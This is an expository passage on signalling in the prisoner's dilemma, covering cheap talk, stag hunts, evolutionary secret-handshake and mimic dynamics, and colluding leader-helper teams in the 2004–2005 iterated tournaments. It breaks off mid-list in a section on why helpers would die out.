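# Signalling and visible strategies in the prisoner's dilemma

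## The prisoner's dilemma and what signals add to it

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that studied game theory for its bearing on nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker named the game when he wanted a version that an audience of psychologists could follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with the story, in which a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison with early parole, and if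 both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge.

Real players often know something about each other before they choose. They talk, they have reputations, and some, such as firms, governments and computer programs, act on rules that outsiders can read. Whether this makes cooperation possible in a single round depends on what kind of information passes between the players and what they want.

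### Why both players defect

Numbers make the argument easier to follow. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention, T (temptation) stands for the 5 that a lone defector earns, R (reward) for the 3 from mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for the 1 from mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) for the 0 that a lone cooperator gets. Any numbers with T > R > P > S give a prisoner's dilemma. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the usual ones, and Robert Axelrod used them in his 1984 work on repeated play.

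If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do. Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + q, which is at least 1. Row can see this without knowing Column's payoffs or believing that Column is rational.

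A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. An outcome with one defector isn't either, because the cooperator could move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Randomising adds no further equilibria, because defecting yields 1 + q more than cooperating on average, where q is the probability that the other player cooperates. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would do better under mutual cooperation.

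### Messages, costly signals and visible strategies

The ways a player can learn about the other differ a good deal in strength. The weakest is a message of the kind economists call cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, though it may still change what the listener believes. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that "costless" means the sender doesn't mind lying, nobody can punish the lie afterwards, and the sender cannot commit to the truth.

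Cheap talk can still be useful in other settings. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability while the employer does not. If she would enjoy the demanding job only when she is able, and the undemanding one only when she isn't, she can say which she is and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, her claim carries no information, because she would make it either way. She may then turn to a costly signal, such as more education than a less able applicant would be willing to complete. A costly signal can carry information about a player's type, a lasting trait that others cannot observe directly, when players of the wrong type find it too expensive or difficult to fake.

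A player who can see the other player's strategy sees the rule that will produce the other's move. The player can then choose a conditional strategy, whose move depends on that rule. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) lists source code, the weights of an AI model, company bylaws and constitutions as rules that could be visible in this way.

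### Why free messages cannot help in one round

Before they move, the players can talk in any language for any fixed number of rounds. They then choose their moves simultaneously, and the payoff table determines their payoffs from those moves alone. A strategy in this longer game specifies what to send and the probability of cooperating after each possible exchange of messages.

1. Take any exchange that has a positive chance of occurring when both players follow their strategies. Suppose that after it Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q.
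2. The talking is over, and Column's rule depends only on the messages. Whatever Row does now, q stays where it is.
3. Let Row change one thing, and defect for certain after this exchange. Row's expected payoff there rises by p(1 + q).
4. That is a gain unless p = 0. In a Nash equilibrium no such gain exists, so p = 0, and the same reasoning gives q = 0.

Every equilibrium of the game with talk therefore ends in mutual defection, with 1 for each player. There are many such equilibria, and they differ only in what the players say on the way. (A rule may still prescribe cooperation after some exchange that never happens, but then the cooperation never happens either.)

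Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to an announced plan. The message is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true, and self-committing if the speaker would have reason to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. "I will cooperate" fails both tests. The speaker wants the other player to cooperate whether the speaker plans to cooperate (3 rather than 0) or defect (5 rather than 1), and a speaker who is believed does better by breaking the promise. A further difficulty concerns the listener, and I'd rank it above both of these if the aim is mutual cooperation.

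 Even one who trusts the promise completely earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

This is an instance of a more general result. Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, recalls that when players talk publicly and without misunderstandings before a game whose payoffs they all know, they can reach only its Nash equilibrium outcomes and averages of them. Talk can select among equilibria, as a jointly tossed coin would, but the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium.

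Blume adds that imperfect language can sometimes give players higher payoffs than perfect language. In the game of Chicken, two players who understand each other perfectly and share equally can get at most 3.5 each. If each has a one-in-three chance of not understanding the other's vocabulary, the average payoff rises to about 3.67. Such misunderstandings do not help in the prisoner's dilemma either. A mediator could achieve the same results by privately recommending to each player a move that the player finds it best to make, and no player who maximises payoff would follow a recommendation to cooperate in this game.

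The argument for defecting does not depend on the separate cells in Tucker's story. Farrell and Rabin suggest two reasons why so many textbooks insist on them. Real prisoners in one room might change the game, for example by credibly threatening to kill an informer, and real people's payoffs may differ from those in the table.

### The stag hunt, where a message can help

With slightly different payoffs, talk can affect what players choose. In the stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone.

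| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Mutual cooperation (stag, stag) is now a Nash equilibrium, since a hunter who leaves it drops from 4 to 3. Mutual hare hunting is also an equilibrium. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability q expects 4q from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, and so should hunt stag when q exceeds 3/4. A hunter with no information who sets q at 1/2 expects only 2 from the stag and should hunt hare. The rational choice depends on what each hunter believes about the other, which Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, identifies as the difference from the prisoner's dilemma. A message that raises q above 3/4 is therefore enough to make stag the better choice. The message "I will hunt stag" is also easy to believe, because a hunter who plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever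 the other does and so gains nothing by lying.

That last feature depends on the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin discuss a version in which each player gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, while a player who hunts rabbits alone gets 8. Both equilibria remain, but now even a rabbit hunter wants the other player to hunt the stag. Robert Aumann had argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that announcing a plan to hunt the stag conveys nothing in such a game, because every player would announce it. Farrell and Rabin saw merit in this argument but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate.

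*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) examined the dispute in a laboratory experiment with 160 people in Manchester. Each person played one of two stag hunts for ten rounds, with a new opponent each time. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose…" and were told that this was not binding. Where the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did, messages raised coordination on the better equilibrium from 2% of outcomes to 70%. In the version that Aumann's argument covers, they raised it from 5.5% to 18.5%.

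People announced much the same things in both games, but after both players had announced the better option, more than 96% of choices followed it in the first game and fewer than half in the second. In the second game, mismatches, in which one player trusted and the other did not, rose from 27% to 47% of outcomes. Aumann's prediction of no effect was therefore a little too strong, but the prediction of "a good deal" of effect was less accurate.

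In the prisoner's dilemma, as in that second game, each player wants the other to cooperate whatever they plan to do themselves, and this is what undermined talk there. The prisoner's dilemma also lacks the good equilibrium that made talk worth trying in the second game.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the players meet only once and maximise their payoffs. If they meet repeatedly, a player can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* calls repetition perhaps the most effective remedy theorists have found for inefficient equilibria. Repetition also lets early moves serve as signals. Other models replace the calculating players with a population in which successful strategies spread.

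It also assumes that sending a signal does not reduce any type's payoff. Making the signal costly is not enough to change the outcome. If Row gives up 2 to send a signal, that loss is the same whatever Row does next, and defecting still earns 1 + q more than cooperating. Costly signals matter when the players differ in what they want or will do, so that there is a cooperative type worth recognising, and when the other types would lose more than they gain by faking the signal.

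Players' motives can also change the game. Suppose guilt over betraying a cooperator lowers the temptation payoff from 5 to 5 − g. Once g exceeds 2, cooperating is the best reply to cooperation, while defecting remains the best reply to defection, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Farrell and Rabin interpret the experimental record this way: at moderate stakes, people behave as if they want to cooperate provided the other does. A message could then help for the same reason it helps in a stag hunt. *Promises and Conventions* builds a theory of agreements before play on a related motive, a dislike of lying that people weigh against what the lie would gain them and the harm it would do to others.

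The remaining assumption, in step 2, is that q stays fixed whatever Row does. Letting one player see the other's *move* does not remove the problem. If Row moves first and Column watches, Column earns 5 rather than 3 by defecting on a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 by defecting on a defector. Row can work this out, so Row defects too. David Hume described two farmers who lose their harvests in this way because neither will help first.

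If Column can see Row's *strategy* and respond to it, Row can change Column's move by changing strategy, so the dominance argument no longer applies. Programs that read each other's code can then sustain mutual cooperation, an outcome called a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues treat this visibility as a matter of degree, ranging from each program receiving the other's exact code to each learning nothing about it, as in the ordinary game.

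### Populations instead of players

Evolutionary models replace the reasoning player with a large population in which each member has a strategy. Members play in random pairs, and each strategy's share of the population changes according to its payoff. In the usual version, the replicator dynamics, a strategy's new share equals its old share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Strategies with above-average payoffs therefore grow, and those with below-average payoffs shrink. The process can represent inheritance or, more loosely, people copying whatever works.

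A rare strategy invades a population if it grows from a small share. When 1% of a population defects and the rest cooperate, defectors average 4.96 and cooperators 2.97, so the defectors' share rises to about 1.7% after one generation. If instead 1% cooperate among defectors, the cooperators average 0.03 against the defectors' 1.04, and their share falls to about 0.03% in a generation. The biologist John Maynard Smith gave the general condition for a resident strategy to resist any small group of identical invaders. Residents must earn more against residents than invaders do. If the two earn the same against residents, then residents must earn more against invaders than invaders earn against each other.

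Unconditional defection meets this condition when the only alternative is unconditional cooperation, because defecting against a defector earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. A free signal makes other invaders possible. A few mutants can recognise each other by a signal that nobody else sends, known as a secret handshake. If they defect against residents and cooperate with each other, they earn 1 against residents, as residents do, and 3 among themselves, so defection fails the second half of Maynard Smith's test.

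## Free signals in an evolving population

The proof that free messages cannot help assumes that players notice profitable deviations and take them. In an evolving population, nobody deviates until a mutation produces the deviation, and the population can change considerably before then. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, introduced the "secret handshake" mutant, which benefits from this delay.

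Robson's argument covers games with several evolutionarily stable strategies (strategies that pass Maynard Smith's test) that earn different payoffs. The mutant destroys any of them that earns less than another. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, so the mutant has no better stable state to reach. It can still invade, but the population it creates is not stable.

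### The handshake and the mimic

Suppose handshakers make up a share x of a large population and everyone else is a defector who sends nothing. Defectors earn 1 against anyone. Handshakers earn 3 from each other and 1 from defectors, so they average 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. Their advantage is 2x, which is tiny when they are rare. Under the replicator dynamics, handshakers who start at 1% take about 55 generations to reach half of the population, and about five more to pass 99%.

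Now a mimic appears, which sends the signal but defects against everybody. At first it meets almost only handshakers, and earns 5 where they earn 3. When mimics make up a share m of the population, they average 5 − 4m and the handshakers average 3(1 − m), so the mimics are always ahead by 2 − m. Mimics that start at 1% of the population pass 50% in nine generations and 99% in thirteen, and everyone then earns 1 again.

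The handshake keeps out the old defectors, since a silent defector among handshakers earns 1 against their 3, but it doesn't keep out a defector who sends the signal. In the stag hunt from the previous section, by contrast, the mimic dies out. Handshakers who hunt stag together invade a population of hare hunters because they average 3 + x against 3. Once they have taken over, a mimic who signals and then hunts hare earns 3, while the handshakers earn 4 from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Robson's conclusion that signalling can move a population to the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only delays the return of universal defection.

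### A second signal restarts cooperation

After the collapse, everyone sends the old signal and defects. A new handshaker who used that signal would cooperate with all of them and earn 0. But a handshaker who uses a signal that nobody else sends is in the same position as the original handshaker among silent defectors. Handshakers like it take over in the same way, until a mutation produces a defector that sends the new signal.

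The old signal can become useful again in the meantime. Defectors gain nothing by sending a signal that no longer attracts cooperation, so those that send it can disappear from the population by chance. Suppose handshakers using the old signal make up a share y of the population and its mimics a share m, while everyone else defects without sending it. The handshakers earn 3y from each other, nothing from the mimics and 1 − y − m from the rest, or 1 + 2y − m in total. The rest earn 1, so handshakers do better than the rest only while there are fewer than two mimics per handshaker. The mimics earn 1 + 4y, more than either, so even a few of them will end the next period of cooperation early.

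Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied how long the two phases of this cycle last. Their handshake may carry a cost, like the signals in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026), but the cycle also occurs without one. According to their working paper, as the probability of mutation goes to zero, cooperation occurs on average half the time. In the version published in 2001, they claim only that it occurs "a positive fraction of the time".

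One would expect a half if a single suitable mutant ended each phase, and if handshakers and mimics were equally likely to arise and to spread. The second condition is demanding, as the numbers below illustrate, so the published wording is safer. In simulations with more frequent mutation, Wiseman and Yilankaya found that cooperation could last for long periods. It did better when the payoff for mutual cooperation was much higher than for mutual defection, and the payoff for defecting alone was only slightly higher still. To their surprise, a higher payoff for defecting alone sometimes raised the level of cooperation.

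### How much of the time a population cooperates

Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, examined what happens when players have more signals to choose from. A strategy specifies which of k signals to send, counting silence as one, and whether to cooperate or defect after each signal the other player might send. There are k choices of signal and 2^k combinations of responses, so there are k × 2^k possible strategies. That is 2 strategies with one signal, 8 with two, 24 with three and 10,240 with ten.

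The signals have no meaning at first. Santos and colleagues modelled a finite population and could calculate the proportion of time it spends in each state. Having more signals available helped the cooperative strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperation predominates in their model when mutation is slow enough and there are many signals, though this also depends on the payoffs.

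A smaller model with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 makes the reasons visible. Take 50 players who each play all the others. At each step one player leaves a copy of itself, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces a random player. Very occasionally a copy mutates into one of the other strategies, each equally likely. If mutation is rare enough, a mutant strategy either spreads to all 50 players or disappears before the next one arrives. Write f_i for the mutants' average payoff when there are i of them, and g_i for the residents'. The chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over is then

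1 / (1 + Σ (g_1/f_1)(g_2/f_2)…(g_j/f_j)), with the sum running over j from 1 to 49.

A mutant that always earns the same as the residents has a 1/50, or 2%, chance of taking over. A lone handshaker among defectors has nobody to cooperate with and earns exactly 1, as they do, so only luck can increase the number of handshakers from one to two. Selection then favours them, which raises a lone handshaker's chance of taking over to 13%. A lone mimic among handshakers earns 5 straight away and has a 42% chance of taking over.

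Applying the formula to every pair of strategies gives the long-run share of time in which the whole population cooperates.

| Signals available | Strategies | Time spent cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 19% |
| 3 | 24 | 35% |

With only one signal available, everyone sends it, and a lone cooperator earns 0 and leaves no copies. As the number of signals grows without limit, the share of time approaches about 79%.

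Extra signals help partly because a random mutant is less likely to send the one the cooperators use, so a true mimic takes longer to appear. In addition, selection does not act on replies to signals that nobody sends, so these replies drift. A population of defectors may start cooperating with an unused signal without affecting its payoffs. The first handshaker to send that signal then earns 5 from each resident and has an 80% chance of taking over. Drift can also leave cooperators open to a defector with a new signal, which is why the share does not approach 100%.

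The temptation payoff and population size also affect cooperation. With two signals, lowering the temptation payoff from 5 to 4 raises the share of time spent cooperating from 19% to about 25%, because mimics gain less. Raising the population from 50 to 200 lowers that share to about 11%. A lone handshaker's chance falls from 13% to 7% in the larger population, since it takes longer for enough handshakers to accumulate by luck, while the mimic's chance hardly changes. All these percentages would differ under another copying rule.

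Frequent mutation would undermine the calculation, because several mutants would exist at once and mimics might already be present when the handshakers began to spread. Robson's invasion, by contrast, works even in an infinite population and needs no further mutation once a few handshakers exist.

### Green beards and tags

A signal can also be an inherited visible trait. Biologists call a gene a "green beard" if it gives its carriers a recognisable mark and makes them help others who have the mark. If no individual could have the mark without also being helpful, no mimic could arise, and the helpers would face none of the trouble described above. Many biologists have doubted that one gene could produce both the mark and the selective helping.

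In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (2001), Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod simulated agents that each had a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. An agent gave up a small amount of its own payoff to give a partner a larger benefit whenever the difference between their tags was no greater than the agent's tolerance. Agents with higher payoffs left more copies, and tags and tolerances occasionally mutated. Agents had no memory of earlier encounters and no reason to expect help in return, yet donation became common. Clusters of agents with nearly the same tag grew because their members helped each other. Agents with lower tolerances then exploited these clusters by receiving help while giving little, and other clusters replaced them.

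In *Does similarity breed cooperation?* (2002), Roberts and Sherratt objected that the rule always forced agents with identical tags to help each other, because their tags differed by zero and a tolerance could not fall below zero. Such pairs were common, since successful agents passed on exact copies of their tags. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse to help others with the same tag, cooperation did not become established.

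The objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain cooperation with tags alone. A mimic is an agent that has the right tag but refuses to help, and the original rule did not let agents refuse to help others with identical tags. The simulation still describes cases where something outside the model compels similar agents to help each other, as a shared gene might, but it cannot explain why they would help if they could refuse.

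Jansen and van Baalen, in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics* (2006), included the possibility of cheating and varied how tightly the genes for beard colour and altruism were linked. They found that altruism could persist, with many beard colours existing side by side, when separate, loosely linked genes produced the two traits. The population was highly unstable and lost its altruists when the traits were always inherited together, even though tight linkage should make the beard a reliable sign of altruism.

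Loose linkage allows cheats to acquire a colour that altruists use, but it also allows altruism to become associated with another colour that few cheats have yet. Altruists can thus keep changing the mark by which they recognise each other, much as handshakers in the earlier models escape to an unused signal. This requires some spatial structure, because individuals must be a little more likely to meet others like themselves than random mixing would allow, but Jansen and van Baalen found that a weakly structured population was enough.

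### Automata that evolve a conversation

A tag is a single fixed mark, and the handshakes so far have been single signals. Miller, Butts and Rode (2002), in *Communication and cooperation*, let whole conversations evolve. Each of their 50 agents was a machine with four internal states. In each state, the machine either sent one of two tokens or chose its final move, and the token it received in reply determined its next state. The tokens had no built-in meaning. A machine that had chosen its move sent a blank token, which revealed that it had chosen but not which move. Once both machines had chosen, they played a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

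In every generation, each machine played each of the others once. To fill each place in the next generation, the simulation drew two machines at random and copied the one with the better average score. It then mutated half of the copies, changing either the action in one state or one of the links between states. Sending signals did not lower a machine's score, but a machine that never reached a decision scored −5, and a partner left waiting for it scored 2.

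Most of the time, nearly all games ended in mutual defection. Miller and colleagues had expected no systematic cooperation, but it occasionally broke out. They counted a generation as cooperative when both players cooperated in at least 10% of its games. By this measure, there were on average 3.5 outbreaks per 1,000 generations, each lasting an average of 4.5 generations. Cooperative generations made up 1.6% of the run. In a longer run of 50,000 generations, the median gap between outbreaks was about 155 generations, and the gaps ranged from 2 to 1,537.

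To check that random mutation alone was not producing the outbreaks, they switched selection off. Cooperation rates then swung wildly from one generation to the next, without distinct episodes. The machines' internal workings supplied a better explanation, and it closely follows Robson's handshake and mimic:

1. Most machines defect at once without talking. Long conversations are risky for defectors, since an extra state gives mutations another chance to make a machine cooperate by mistake or talk forever.
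2. The states that a silent defector never enters are free to accumulate mutations. A single further mutation, in the opening state, can bring them into use. Most of the resulting machines do badly, but a few send a token, cooperate if they hear one in return and defect if they hear nothing.
3. Such a machine scores the same as the silent defectors until chance produces a second one. The two then earn 3 from each other, their kind spreads quickly, and conversations become longer and more varied.
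4. A mutation changes the final move of one of these machines from cooperation to defection. The new machine inherits the full handshake from its parent and needs to learn nothing, so it exploits everyone it meets and spreads.
5. The population now consists of machines that talk and then defect. Talk gradually dies away, and silent defection returns.

The fourth step is why a complicated handshake gives less protection than one might hope. An outsider would struggle to guess it, but the dangerous mimics are the cooperators' own offspring.

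More states and more tokens still made cooperation more common. Miller and colleagues ran 480 simulations with 3 to 12 states and 1 to 4 tokens. Near the average settings, one more state added about 8 cooperative generations per 1,000, and one more token added about 12. They suspected that in larger machines, a mutation that changed the final move was more likely to damage something else as well. Some large machines also trapped mimics in conversations that harmed the mimics. Several handshakes could exist at once, so a mimic of one did not eliminate the others.

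The gains were modest. With 12 states and 4 tokens, the equation fitted to the results gives about 112 cooperative generations per 1,000, and a generation needs only a tenth of its games to end in mutual cooperation to count as cooperative. The populations were small and had no spatial structure, and mutation was frequent, so the conditions were very different from those under which Santos and colleagues found that cooperation predominates. The outbreaks still show that handshakes can arise without being built into the model.

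### Exploration and neighbours

If mutation produces both handshakers and their mimics, cooperation may be highest at some intermediate mutation rate. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for this rate in a population of 2,500 players in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*. A player due to update its strategy had a small probability of trying a random one, which they call exploration. Otherwise, it compared payoffs with a random neighbour and tended to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour had done better.

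Players could send a signal or stay silent. Silence counts as a second signal, so they had the eight strategies counted above. They then played a donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. Two strategies had no reasoning cost. One was to signal and always cooperate, and the other was to stay silent and always defect. The other six, including the handshake and the mimic, incurred a reasoning cost.

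On grids and other networks where players had about four neighbours each, cooperation peaked when players explored about once in 1,000 updates. That amounts to two or three explorers in each round of 2,500 updates. At one in 100,000, a population that began with silent defectors stayed that way. At one in 10,000, handshakers eventually broke through and cooperation surged, but long periods of defection separated the surges. At one in 100 or more, new strategies appeared everywhere at once and broke up groups of cooperators before they could grow. (At still higher rates, cooperation rises towards one half, but only because the players are choosing almost at random.)

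Unlike in Robson's cycle, cooperation here collapses without anyone forging the signal, because the cooperators have stopped checking it. Handshakers first displace silent defectors, and unconditional cooperators, who save the reasoning cost, then spread among the handshakers. The cooperation ends when silent players invade who defect against those who signal and cooperate with those who don't. They exploit the unconditional cooperators and do well with each other. Handshakers would have stopped them, because they defect against silent players, but by then too few handshakers are left. Finally, silent defectors exploit these silent players.

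The result depends on players interacting only with their neighbours. In a population where everyone could meet everyone, cooperation failed completely without exploration and barely rose with it. The reasoning cost explains at least part of this. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a reasoning cost of 0.3, handshakers would earn 1 + 2x − 0.3 against the silent defectors' 1, so they would lose ground until their share x exceeded 15%. Rare handshakers in a large mixed population seldom meet each other that often. On a grid, a handshaker with just one other handshaker among its four neighbours already plays a quarter of its games with its own type. In Song and colleagues' snapshots of the grid, handshakers formed an outer shell around groups of cooperators and kept the defectors away from them.

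More connections did not always make exploration useful. In networks where a few players had very many neighbours, cooperation was nearly complete without exploration, and adding exploration only reduced it.

The dilemma in these simulations was also fairly weak. Song and colleagues measured its strength by c/(b − c), the ratio of what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator to what each player gains from mutual cooperation. Their main simulations kept this ratio at or below 0.3, and the benefit of exploration shrank when the dilemma was strong or reasoning carried a large penalty. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the corresponding ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, more than three times their upper limit.

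## Signals made of moves in repeated-game tournaments

The evolving populations sent their signals before the game, separately from the moves that earned payoffs. Players who meet for many rounds don't need a separate channel, because each sees the other's earlier moves. A player might open with defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect, and treat any opponent who opens the same way as one of its own group. This secret handshake uses up rounds in which the player could have been earning more.

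Repetition also allows cooperation without a handshake. A program called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated game, in which every program played every other and the highest total score won.

### The anniversary tournaments

To mark twenty years since Axelrod's book, Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised new competitions in 2004 and 2005. They kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 but added leagues with noise, which occasionally reversed a move, and let people enter more than one program. Teams from Southampton and Graz both realised that a program could then win by having other entries give it points.

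*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the Southampton design, in which one program is the leader and the rest are helpers. The leader and the helpers have different opening codes, and each program plays its whole code whatever the opponent does.

| | Against the leader's code | Against a helper's code | Against anyone else |
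|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | cooperates | defects | cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |
| **Helper** | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

(The leader needs a rule for its own code because each program also plays a copy of itself.)

Over 200 rounds, a leader that defects on a cooperating helper earns nearly 1,000 points. A competitor that plays the same helper soon ends up in mutual defection and earns about 200. Each helper therefore adds about 800 points to the leader's lead over such a competitor.

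The Graz team called its leader the Godfather and its helpers Hitmen. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that they worried about outsiders who might match the code by luck and then exploit a Hitman for the rest of the match. Their programs therefore repeat the handshake:

1. The Godfather cooperates once while the Hitman defects.
2. The Godfather's next two moves tell the Hitman when the next check is due. The four possible pairs stand for cycles of 8, 15, 19 and 26 rounds.
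3. Until then the Godfather defects and the Hitman cooperates.
4. If either program sees a move that breaks the pattern, it treats the opponent as an outsider. The Hitman then always defects, and the Godfather plays an improved tit-for-tat that can break out of cycles of retaliation.

The Godfather loses between 5 and 9 points on each check. Its two message moves are random, so it loses an average of 7 points per cycle. The average cycle lasts 17 rounds, so the Godfather gets about 4.6 points a round instead of 5.

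Graz also submitted an "Emperor" with more than 10,000 numbered clones, of which the organisers admitted one. Southampton's four teams of 28 made up 112 of the 223 programs in 2004, and its programs took the first three places in the league without noise. The winner scored 117,057, and the best program from outside Southampton scored 100,611. Slany and Kienreich calculated that with another 100 clones, their own leader would have scored 196,291 instead of 96,291, while Southampton's would have scored 137,057. Their complaint has some merit, but their calculation also shows how little the ranking depended on skill at the game.

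Southampton also won the noisy league in 2004, by 13% according to Rogers and colleagues. In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. The Godfather won the noiseless league with the help of 20 Hitmen, and Southampton won the noisy league by 5%. In a separate league that allowed only one entry per author, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

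Limits on team size are hard to enforce. Slany and Kienreich entered two more colluding programs under the name of Constantin Ionescu, an invented student from Timișoara, and nobody noticed. They even put spelling mistakes in his email. In the single-entry league, they initially suspected two low-scoring programs of giving up points to help the winner. But the two programs also gave way to Graz's own entry, which had no arrangement with them, so the Graz team concluded that the apparent collusion was most likely an accident.

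Slany and Kienreich also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether one will exploit the other's cooperation. The proof builds a program that starts defecting only if an arbitrary computation finishes, so a perfect collusion detector would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. I doubt this matters much to a tournament organiser, who can run two programs for 200 rounds and see what they do. The accidental case is more troubling, because even a complete record of the moves doesn't show whether anybody planned them.

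### How long the code should be

An opponent that moves at random matches a particular code of n moves with probability 2^−n. The Southampton team uses two codes, so the chance of a false match is twice that, or 25% for three moves, 1.6% for seven and 0.2% for ten. A false match can be expensive, since a helper that takes an outsider for the leader lets it defect unpunished. (In the competitions, helpers also checked that a supposed fellow helper went on cooperating.)

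The leader loses more points with a longer code. When two randomly chosen codes meet, the four outcomes are equally likely, so a player earns an average of (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points per move. The leader could otherwise earn 5 points per move from a helper, so it loses about 2.75 points on each coded move. With a seven-move code, it loses about 19 of a possible 1,000 points per helper.

Rogers and colleagues tested codes of 1 to 16 moves against 18 standard programs. Without noise, the leader did best with a code of about seven moves. Shorter codes did much worse because of false matches, and results declined only gradually as codes got longer than seven moves. The best length did not depend on the size of the team or the number of competitors.

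Noise makes long codes unreliable. If each move has a 10% chance of being reversed, a ten-move code arrives intact with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, and both players' codes arrive intact only 12% of the time. With seven-move codes, both arrive intact 23% of the time. The best plain code in the noisy tournament had just three moves. It let team-mates recognise each other 53% of the time, but it also matched a quarter of random opponents.

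Southampton borrowed the error-correcting codes that engineers use to solve the same problem when they send data over an unreliable line. Such a code adds redundant moves, chosen so that any two valid sequences differ in several places. A sequence with one or two wrong moves is then still closer to the intended one than to any other. The Hamming code turns a four-move word into seven moves and can correct one error, while the BCH code turns a five-move word into fifteen moves and can correct three.

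| Code | Moves used | Random opponents falsely matched | Team-mates who recognise each other | Leader's score relative to tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 25% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Hamming | 7 | 12.5% | 72% | 1.18 |
| BCH | 15 | 6% | 89% | 1.22 |

The last column comes from tournaments with one leader and four helpers, and the recognition rates assume 10% noise. A code that tolerates errors may also accept a random opponent whose moves are close enough to the signal. A plain seven-move code has far fewer false matches than the Hamming code of the same length, but that is of little use when team-mates fail to recognise each other three times out of four. More redundancy isn't always better. Joining two Hamming blocks into a fourteen-move code almost eliminated false matches, but team-mates recognised each other only about half the time.

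With the BCH code, noise helped the team win. A leader with one helper won none of the tournaments without noise and 48% of those with 10% noise. A leader with four helpers won 90% and 96%, respectively.

Noise lowers the scores of other strategies more than those of helpers who have recognised each other. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection starts a long exchange of retaliation, and over a long match their average payoff falls towards 2.25 a round. Two helpers who have recognised each other ignore accidents. Each cooperates successfully 90% of the time, so they average 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89.

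### Why the helpers would die out

A tournament rewards only the top score, so the helpers' own scores don't matter. In an evolving population they matter a great deal. Suppose there is no noise and matches are long enough to ignore the cost of the code. Let h be the share of helpers and r the share of tit-for-tat players, with leaders making up the rest. The average payoffs per round are then

- 3 + 2h for leaders, who earn 5 from helpers and 3 from everyone else
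- 3 − 2h for tit-for-tat players, who earn 1 from helpers and 3 from everyone else
- 3h + r for helpers, who earn 3 from each other, 1 from tit-for-tat players and nothing from leaders.

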